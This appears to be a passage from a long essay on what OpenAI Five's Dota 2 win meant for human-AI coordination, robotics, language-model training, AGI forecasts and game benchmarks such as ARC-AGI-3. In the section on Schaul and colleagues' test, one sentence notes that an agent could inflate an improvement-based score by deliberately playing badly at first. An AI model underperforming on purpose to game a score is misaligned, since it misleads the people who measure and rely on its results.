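Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent throughout. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both of the others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person paired with it did better than two people playing together.

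In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent would wait for a soup that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if everyone would walk in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. If so, the people were supplying much of the coordination.

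The agent that did best with people also used PPO, so the algorithm does not explain why the self-play agent did worse. Unlike the self-play agent, it had trained with a partner that behaved a little like a person.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents from the 2019 study, including those trained with a human model, can still get stuck when they play with people. Even in the simplest kitchen, if someone leaves plates on several counters, an agent may stand in a corner, or pick up an onion and put it down again, although it can do everything the task requires next.

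Researchers have since tried to give agents more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several ways of sharing the work. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The paper's analysis suggests that ordinary self-play alone falls short because the habit learned through it suited only about half of the situations in which the choice of habit mattered. The agent needed other habits for the rest.

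Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that training an agent in many kitchens might force it to learn general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens and the partners together. In 100 kitchens new to all the agents, the methods that trained in a single kitchen failed, while the agent trained with both kinds of variety outperformed a version trained without varied partners. A study with 73 people also favored it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) instead had AI coding agents write the cook's policy as a computer program. Their only instruction was to get the best score when the program played with a copy of itself, the same goal that had led the 2019 agents to develop private habits. Yet the paper concludes that coding agents can cooperate with partners they have not practised with. A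 plausible reason is that models trained on human writing and code already share many conventions.

Games that require players to talk to one another are harder still. Noam Brown, then at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that these were the next major challenge, and gave Diplomacy as an example. Four years later, he helped build Cicero, a Meta program that negotiated with people in online Diplomacy games and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Unlike OpenAI Five, Cicero learned from records of human games and used a language model to write its messages.

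These results do not prove that OpenAI Five was a bad teammate. It trained with random line-ups, varied items and other deliberate disturbances, while each of the 2019 cooks trained in one unchanging kitchen. Dota 2 is also more forgiving of poor coordination, because teammates can spend minutes in different parts of the map, whereas two cooks who block each other in a corridor both stop working. But this also makes a pleasant match weaker evidence of good coordination. Carroll and colleagues made this point about Dota 2, suggesting that its mixed teams may have succeeded because of the program's individual ability.

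The win over OG shows that Gates was right about teamwork in a narrow sense, because five separately controlled heroes learned from a shared reward to combine their attacks without exchanging messages. It does not show that the network could work out what an unfamiliar partner was trying to do, and the games it played alongside people were measured too loosely to settle whether it could.

### A robot hand

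New Equipment Digest reported in 2018 that OpenAI's Dota 2 bots could not apply the strategy or tactics they had learned to other games, even similar ones.

The method carried over better than the skill. In *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed the main game-playing programs and found that later ones for Honor of Kings and mahjong followed frameworks similar to those of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. They took this as a sign of "a certain degree of universality". Mahjong usually has four players, each playing alone, so it falls outside the two-team games that Berner and colleagues had in mind. The resemblance is loose, though, and each program still needed its own design and training.

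Controlling a robot hand is a much more distant task. OpenAI designed a system called Dactyl to make a commercial hand with five fingers and 24 joints turn a block in its palm until a chosen face pointed the right way. Almost everything but the training software was new. That software, called Rapid, ran PPO across thousands of processors. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., 2018) reports that OpenAI reused it from OpenAI Five "without any modifications".

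| Part | OpenAI Five | Dactyl |
|---|---|---|
| Training software and algorithm | Rapid, running PPO | The same |
| Practice environment | Dota 2 itself | A physics simulator with a model of the hand |
| Input to the policy | About 16,000 values | 22 values: fingertip positions, object position, and rotation still needed |
| Output | Game commands | One of 11 adjustments for each joint it controlled |
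| Reward | Winning, gold, towers and so on | Turning the object toward the target, +5 for reaching it, −20 for dropping it |
| Practice partner | Copies of itself | None |
| Vision | None | A separate network trained on simulated camera images |
| Simulated practice | 45,000 years | About 100 years |

The hard part was moving the policy from the simulator to the real hand, because the simulator could not represent soft rubber fingertips or stretching tendons. A policy that relied on the simulator's exact physics would fail on the robot, so the team varied the object's size and weight, the friction, and the direction of gravity from one practice run to the next. The Dota team had similarly varied the health and speed of the game's units. The robotics team also added random errors to the position readings and delays to the hand's movements.

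OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports that the policy needed about three years of simulated practice to learn the task with none of this variety, and about 100 years with all of it. Rapid made that manageable by producing 100 years of practice in 50 hours.

The researchers counted how many target positions the hand reached in a row, up to a maximum of 50, before it dropped the object or ran out of time. Each median for the real hand comes from ten attempts.

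| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked with markers | 50 | 13 |
| Block, tracked with cameras | 33 | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism, tracked with markers | 30 | 5 |

With the block on the real hand, a policy trained with none of the added variety managed a median of 0 rotations in a row, and one trained without only the varied physics managed 2. For the prism, the researchers continued training a network that could already turn the block. With a sphere, they got only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not varied anything to do with rolling.

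The network's memory seems to have helped it adjust to the object it was holding. After five seconds with a simulated block, the memory contained enough information to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, a policy without memory reached a median of 3.5, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. This adaptation was modest and limited to a range of blocks and conditions that the designers had chosen, but OpenAI Five's record contains no equally direct evidence of adaptation.

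Dactyl is the best evidence that the method carried over. Its task involved a physical object and no opposing team, so it went well beyond the conditions in Berner and colleagues' hypothesis, although it still depended on a simulator. Raiman's claim that reinforcement learning need not be narrow is true of the training software but does not apply to either trained network, because neither could do the other's task.

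OpenAI published Dactyl on 30 July 2018, before its five-player program had beaten even a team of former professionals. The method's usefulness for robots therefore did not depend on the later win over OG.

### From Dota to language models

OpenAI had developed a learning algorithm, scaled it up on hard simulated tasks, and used the result on a physical robot. At the end of the Dactyl announcement, it wrote that its main route toward AGI was to repeat these steps on a larger and larger scale.

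General-purpose models came mostly from a different method, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in large collections of text. OpenAI was already using this method, publishing its first GPT model in June 2018, two weeks before it announced OpenAI Five, and GPT-2 in February 2019, two months before the match with OG. Pretraining needs no simulator, opponent or hand-written reward. The GPT models also used a different type of network, the transformer, while OpenAI Five used an LSTM. By mid-2021, OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team.

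PPO did reach language models, but at a later stage of training. In September 2019, OpenAI researchers used it to adjust GPT-2 toward text that people preferred. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team started with GPT-3 and trained it further in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
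2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings.
3. PPO adjusted the model to raise the score that the second network gave its answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it had started as.

Training a language model on human feedback with PPO shares the clipped objective with OpenAI Five but little else. It uses no self-play, and the reward comes from people's judgments of answers instead of a list of events in a game.

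The InstructGPT paper reports that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, while imitating the contractors' answers took 4.9 and the PPO stage took 60. The PPO stage therefore used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, and about a thirteenth of what OpenAI Five had used by the day it played OG. These small final stages made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

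GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and write simple code before it was trained with PPO. In Dota 2, PPO built all of the network's skill, starting from random parameters. A language model with random parameters produces gibberish, and PPO would learn almost nothing from rankings of gibberish. The breadth that makes language models candidates for general intelligence came from training on text, not from the work on Dota.

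Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger role in training language models. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. This is much closer to what the company learned from Dota, where a known approach kept improving with more computation. Such training still starts with a pretrained model, so it supports the argument about scale more than the idea that practice from scratch leads to generality.

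OpenAI's staff have said they gained more from Dota than an algorithm. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Altman and Sutskever both testified that the project had taught people at OpenAI what large-scale computing could do. Both were interested parties. OpenAI was defending its decision to raise private money, and that decision is easier to justify if Dota revealed a need for enormous computers. The emails from 2017 are better evidence, and they suggest that Dota strengthened Sutskever's existing belief in scale.

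Published research shows some influence from Dota on the study of scale in language models. Berner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and the OpenAI Dota Team on how much training speeds up when each update uses more data. Dota was one of its test cases, although the paper also drew on image recognition and language. In 2020, the three named researchers helped write OpenAI's work on scaling laws, which predicted how language models would improve with more data and computation.

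People moved between the projects too. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor set the research direction for OpenAI Five and developed the first version of Rapid. When Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024, the company credited him with leading development of both OpenAI Five and GPT-4. Berner and colleagues thank Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT papers, for technical discussions and playtesting. The Dota team's experience of running very large training jobs was probably useful later, but we can't tell from this overlap how useful it was.

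Other claims of influence are weaker. Engadget wrote that work on the Dota bot had helped produce Hindsight Experience Replay, an algorithm that lets robots learn from failed attempts. OpenAI researchers published the algorithm in July 2017, a month before the one-on-one bot's debut, and it suits a different family of learning methods from the one PPO belongs to.

By Nadella's account, OpenAI's work on language persuaded Microsoft to change its mind and invest, which is another reason not to give Dota too much credit. PPO and the first GPT both existed before OpenAI Five. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that Dota made OpenAI more willing to pay for large-scale training and gave some of its researchers practice with it.

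## What forecasters inferred and how it turned out

Forecasters could have learned something from OpenAI Five even if nobody had ever built on it. If researchers had underestimated what existing methods could do, the win was a reason to expect AGI sooner. How much sooner depends on how surprising the win was and what was surprising about it.

### How far a win should move a forecast

The usual rule for changing a belief in light of new evidence is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when stated in odds:

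posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds that AGI is near before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the forecaster's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not near.

Suppose that before OpenAI Five played OG, a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She gave OpenAI Five a 90% chance of winning if AGI was near and a 60% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the win raises her odds to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a famous victory can be evidence that AGI is near and still leave someone thinking it probably isn't.

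A loss would have changed her estimate more than the win did, because she had put the probability of a win at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. The likelihood ratio for a loss is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which would have cut her estimate from 20% to about 6%.

The more a forecaster expects a win, the less the win can raise her probability for a claim about AGI. Her new probability can't exceed her old one divided by the probability she gave to the win. If she started at 20% and was 95% sure that the program would win, a win could raise her to at most 20%/0.95, or about 21%.

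A surprising win can justify a larger change in a forecaster's estimate than an expected one, but it doesn't always. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. If she had given the program a 0.3 chance of winning if AGI is near and 0.1 otherwise, the win would raise her estimate to 43%. If she had given it 0.1 in both cases, the win would astonish her, but her estimate should stay at 20%. She would have learned only that Dota 2 is easier for programs than she had thought.

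How much the win over OG should have changed a person's forecast depended on what they already knew. By April 2019, OpenAI's staff had seen the program win ten private games in a row against professional teams, so the result should hardly have changed their forecasts. Someone who knew only about the two public losses at The International had good reason to change theirs more.

### Games in the expert surveys

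Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They asked each respondent when AI would be able to do a few tasks chosen at random from a list of 32. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years.

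Seven of the tasks were contests or tests of game-playing skill. Levermore (2023), who scored the forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had publicly achieved only one of the seven by February 2023.

| Task | Even chance, in years after 2016 | Met by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Yes |
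| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | No |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after 10 minutes' play | 12.4 | No |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they have had | 17.6 | No |

The respondents expected machines to win at StarCraft 39 years before they could do everything. A StarCraft victory in 2019 would have come a few years earlier than they expected, on a task they already considered far from human-level intelligence. They also distinguished winning from learning efficiently. AlphaGo had just won at Go after about a hundred million practice games, but they thought machines would need until about 2034 to win with a human amount of practice.

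Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, and their answers depended on how Grace and colleagues asked it. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked for the number of years until a 90% chance gave a median of ten, while people asked for the probability at ten years gave a median of 70%.

### What counted as winning at StarCraft

The questionnaire asked when an AI system that worked from video of the game would defeat the world's top StarCraft II players "at least 50% of the time". The table in the 2017 paper cuts the description off after "at least 50", so someone who read only the paper would not know about the video condition.

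AlphaStar met neither part, because it received lists of data rather than an image, even in the version that had to move a camera, and it never beat the world's best players. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the report of a later survey, correctly states that AlphaStar did not beat the very best players but mistakenly states that it used video input.

Other forecasters had chosen easier conditions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. When he reviewed his forecasts, he listed this one as too soon to resolve. AlphaStar met his condition that December by beating two professionals with less than three weeks left, although DeepMind did not announce the wins until January. Another forecast about StarCraft did not come true with the same program.

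The dispute over fairness is therefore also a dispute over the wording of the survey question. People who think vision is beside the point will say AlphaStar did what mattered in the question, while those who think players win partly by noticing things on a crowded screen will say it skipped part of the task. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' comparison of AlphaStar with human players complained that critics could keep adding conditions indefinitely, starting with speed, then a virtual mouse, then eyes that cannot take in the whole screen. That complaint is fair when people add conditions after a result, but Grace and colleagues wrote theirs two and a half years before AlphaStar's first match.

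Even a condition written in advance can be hard to apply. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. DeepMind might have been able to add a vision system to AlphaStar, but what it built doesn't show whether it could have. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, avoided this problem by asking only which side could beat the other. He concluded that AI reached a high professional level in 2018, and noted that the comparison depends on how narrowly one defines the task.

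Careful scorers disagreed about whether the Atari task had been achieved. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the standard human scores on a set of Atari games. Zhang and colleagues counted the task as achieved. AI Impacts' *Atari early*, written the following month, judged it more likely than not that the task had become feasible, years ahead of the survey's median. Three years later, Levermore marked it as not achieved. The forecast date also depends on how the 2016 survey answers are combined. Grace and colleagues calculated an even chance by about 2025, while Zhang and colleagues used a different method on the same answers and got late 2033.

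Levermore also revised his judgment about StarCraft, along with one other item, two days after publication, according to an editing note on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the forum version of his post. The revisions worsened the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better.) The whole change came from the other item, which asked whether programs could explain their moves in games. Levermore had taken the experts' StarCraft forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happened.

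Overall, the experts did reasonably well. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and he counted ten that were. They were also fairly good at judging which kinds of task would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. But AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. A forecaster in early 2023 who tracked progress by the game questions would have thought the field was behind schedule, just as it was starting to produce systems that could handle a wide range of tasks.

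Some of the missing game results may reflect a lack of effort rather than difficulty. Angry Birds was the task researchers expected soonest in both 2016 and 2019. No large lab had seriously attempted it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that academic groups, which usually have less computing power than companies, had won its annual competition in most years.

### How little the experts' dates moved

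Zhang and colleagues ran their survey mainly in September and October 2019, about half a year after the OG match. If wins at video games had persuaded researchers that human-level AI was close, their survey answers should have reflected that.

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 289 researchers who answered the question gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 2016 figure, calculated the same way, was 2058, even though the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy because it required only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original question again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could easily be chance, but it is not evidence of rising excitement.

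Forecasts for individual tasks did move closer. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, while those in 2019 expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain this change. But they found no significant correlation between when a respondent expected such milestones and when that respondent expected human-level AI. Most respondents seem to have treated each achievement as evidence about that kind of task.

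*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of three surveys that asked when machines would be able to do every task. The date given a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and several other celebrated game results came between those two surveys. In the 2023 survey the date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

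ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. That does not prove they caused the change, and the 2023 survey also drew on researchers from more conferences, although the paper reports that this had little effect on opinion. Still, a conversational program that anyone could try on their own work seems to have persuaded researchers more than any esports victory had. The likelihood ratio may explain why. A narrow system could plausibly beat OG, but it is much harder to imagine one that drafts letters, explains jokes and fixes code.

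### "Weakly general" AI on Metaculus

Surveys ask people once, whereas forecasting sites let them revise their answers. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, nine months after the OG match, and became one of the most cited sources of AGI dates. The original text, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

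- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation, of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
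- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so that four specialist programs joined together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or report on its progress during the game.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for reinforcement learning because the player has to get through a long series of jumps and ladders before scoring anything. But the question's limit on practice matters more. OpenAI Five played for 394 million hours, nearly four million times that limit. The question requires a modest game skill that a broad system picks up quickly, so a program like OpenAI Five would have contributed nothing toward it, however many champions it beat.

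The forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when a user of the play-money betting site Manifold set up the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* By mid-2025, when 1,645 people had taken part, the median had slipped nearly 16 months to 7 February 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2025 to December 2029.

The forecast slipped even though models improved enormously over that time. One Manifold user who bet against 2025 gave Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule as the reasons. But forecasters did not seem to regard the game by itself as the main obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is a separate question that allows only 30 minutes of practice, and its median in May 2025 was January 2026. That was a year earlier than the median for the full list, which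 allows 100 hours for the game. Only 61 people had answered the separate question, so the comparison is rough.

The harder part may be finding someone to run the test. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly shown one system meeting all four conditions as written. This doesn't show that current models lack the abilities the question was meant to test, since they now score highly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The exam condition is also outdated. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly read more than ten SAT papers, so it could fail that condition even if it were excellent at mathematics.

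The question allows for some judgment. It can resolve on a credible statement by a developer, and if people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. But its median is a forecast of when an AI will meet criteria based on a conversation, two exams and an old video game, so quoting it as "the date of AGI" is misleading.

### Reactions to the bots in 2018 and 2019

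Some people changed their minds in ways the surveys don't show. When OpenAI announced its five-a-side Dota 2 program in June 2018, a strong amateur player wrote in an online discussion that the result was far more surprising than AI's success at Go. Another participant was struck that Dota 2, a much more complex game, seemed to need roughly as much computation as Go. That comparison was premature, because the program had beaten only amateurs and semi-professionals. By the time the program beat OG, OpenAI had used about 22 times as much computation as it had for the version that beat former professionals in August 2018.

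The boldest inference in the discussion came from someone teaching themselves machine learning. They had assumed that the one-on-one bot was about the limit for current training methods, and that a five-player version would take another three to five years, if it was possible at all. They had also believed that one design able to master everything from Dota to shooting games would be AGI, since it could presumably handle the outside world too. Now they would not be surprised to see such a design within two years.

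The first step of that reasoning was sound, because a specific belief about the limits of current methods had turned out to be wrong. The second step failed, because the systems that came closest to generality in the following years were language models, which did so without first mastering Dota or shooting games.

A participant in the same discussion objected that a system would need hundreds of years of practice for each new game, and that collecting so much experience in the real world was impractical. This was a good objection to the idea that a game-playing system could move on to real-world tasks. But the participant overlooked the text that language models learn from, which was real-world data that already existed.

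Experts were also divided about AlphaStar. Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge of Oregon State University, who had not expected such strong play for "another couple of years". It also quoted Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland. He said the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'" and that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. They could both be right, since a program can play well earlier than expected and still have the usual weaknesses of its kind.

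People who shortened their timelines after these matches ended up closer to the truth about the pace of AI than the surveyed researchers whose dates barely moved. The most useful lesson to draw in 2018 was that known methods would keep improving with more computation, and this held for language models too. Anyone who instead expected practice in ever richer games to lead to general intelligence also arrived at a better date, but their reasoning was bad.

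The sceptics have a similarly mixed record. They said that OpenAI Five would not turn into a general system, and it did not. Many were right that the win was little evidence of how the program would cope with anything new. The mistake was to infer from the program's narrowness that AGI was no closer than previously thought. Weak evidence for fast progress does not show that progress is slow, so forecasters who dismissed the Dota result still had to look at other work, including OpenAI's own language models.

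### What forecasters use now

Game results have almost disappeared from the most closely watched AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates to its forecasts, and for most of 2026 these centered on programming. The group uses a model to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

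The model originally estimated that date from coding time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures these horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they preferred to measure uplift, meaning how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. Their reason was that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace an engineer, or whether any would. The uplift method estimates how long the gain in speed (0.5 if engineers work 1.5 times as fast) takes to double, then projects that growth forward.

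Three months later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports METR's main finding that, on a score combining many tests, Anthropic's internal models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

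Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is 1.72). Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

The forecasters' response is a good example of updating on a surprise. Their model simulates many possible futures, so they threw out the ones that did not match METR's estimate. In the median remaining future, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers, arrives in February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date was later, because this implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the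 forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research bears on AGI far more directly than a Dota match does, because such a speedup would help cause the progress that forecasters are trying to predict. The speedup also seems less likely if AGI is decades away, so a likelihood ratio well above 1.5 in favor of earlier AGI seems reasonable.

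The estimate covers only one company, and METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. METR itself calls the 80% a guess. The score whose growth sped up comes mostly from tests with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, the same features that made researchers like games.

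## What unfamiliar games show about general-purpose models

Games have clear goals and results that a computer can check, which makes them as useful for testing breadth as for testing skill at one game. A tester can give one system many games it has never played, instead of letting developers spend ten months on Dota 2. The developers cannot prepare the system for any particular game, so it has to learn each one itself.

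### One agent, many games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a test of this kind in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, eight years before the OG match. They wrote that researchers used to argue that serious progress on chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, and they answered "well, no". They wanted a score that nobody could raise much by mastering one game.

They based it on a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The intelligence of an agent π is

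Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

OpenAI Five would earn reward in only one term of this sum. Even if a million bits were enough to describe Dota 2, that term would have a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), so playing Dota perfectly could not make up for being unable to play tic-tac-toe.

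Schaul and colleagues defended giving simple environments the most weight. They argued that complex games still count for a lot together because there are far more of them. They added that people would question the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who couldn't tie his shoes.

Nobody can run Legg and Hutter's test as it stands because K, like the terms in Chollet's formula, is incomputable. The sum also doesn't account for how long an agent takes to act. Schaul and colleagues therefore restricted the environments to games written in a game description language, a compact code that a computer can turn into a playable game. They replaced K with the length of a game's code plus the logarithm of the game's running time. A tester draws games at random, favoring simple ones, and averages the agent's scores instead of summing over every game.

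The agent gets a time budget for each game. It signals when it has finished practising, and only its play after that counts. If testers scored improvement instead, an agent could raise its score by playing badly on purpose at the start.

The result depends on the language used to describe the games. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, so the same game would have very different weights. The free practice is a bigger problem for judging general intelligence, because an agent that needs nearly its whole budget to learn a game can score as well as one that understands it within a minute. Developers who know the language could also generate millions of games and train on them in advance.

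### Rules that change without warning

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, doubted that playing many games was enough. In general game-playing competitions, programs almost always have access to a model of each game, which they can use to try out moves before making them. The paper argues that this access solves much of the problem for them.

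Their alternative takes its name from Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for situations in which nobody has a basis for calculating probabilities, unlike a dice roll, whose odds are known. In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the rules, the rewards, and the available actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. In one example, the rook in a chess game starts to move like a bishop. In a harder one, a program that has learned only backgammon has to play checkers with the remaining pieces.

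The proposed benchmark would train a program on, say, ordinary chess and test it on variants, such as chess with a shuffled starting position. The program would then have to play poker and backgammon after perhaps five to ten demonstration games, with no simulator to search.

OpenAI Five went through a mild version of the easier test each time Valve updated Dota 2, though OpenAI's engineers did much of the adapting.

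Taken literally, the definition is too demanding. If the rules could change into anything, experience would be useless and people would fail too. People cope with new rules because these usually resemble something they know. Samothrakis and colleagues accept that agents might need hints that connect a new game to earlier knowledge. Their proposal also lacks a standard of human performance for comparison. A chess player who has watched ten games of poker is still a bad poker player, so a program's failure at the same task would be hard to interpret.

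They were pessimistic about large language models, which they said failed at tasks ranging from addition to reasoning. That judgment was soon outdated, since language models now do better at unfamiliar games than other systems.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The main test of this kind in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games built by an in-house studio. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses another 55, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

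Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The instructions to a model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and otherwise explain only how to reply.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided even conventions such as green meaning "go". The games rely instead on ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and that things fall. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

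The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game once. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game, though a typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48%. Because the foundation discarded games that too few people completed, the benchmark can show where models fall behind people, but not which puzzles are hard for people and easy for models.

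Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on finishing. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual setup for such games, gives the official scorer's formula for a completed level:

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

Here a is the number of actions the player took, and h is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% on that game.

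Because of the squaring, a score of 25% could mean that a model finished every game with twice as many actions as people need. The scorer counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score, which would be impossible in Dota 2.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

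ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, and that users complained about its faults. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

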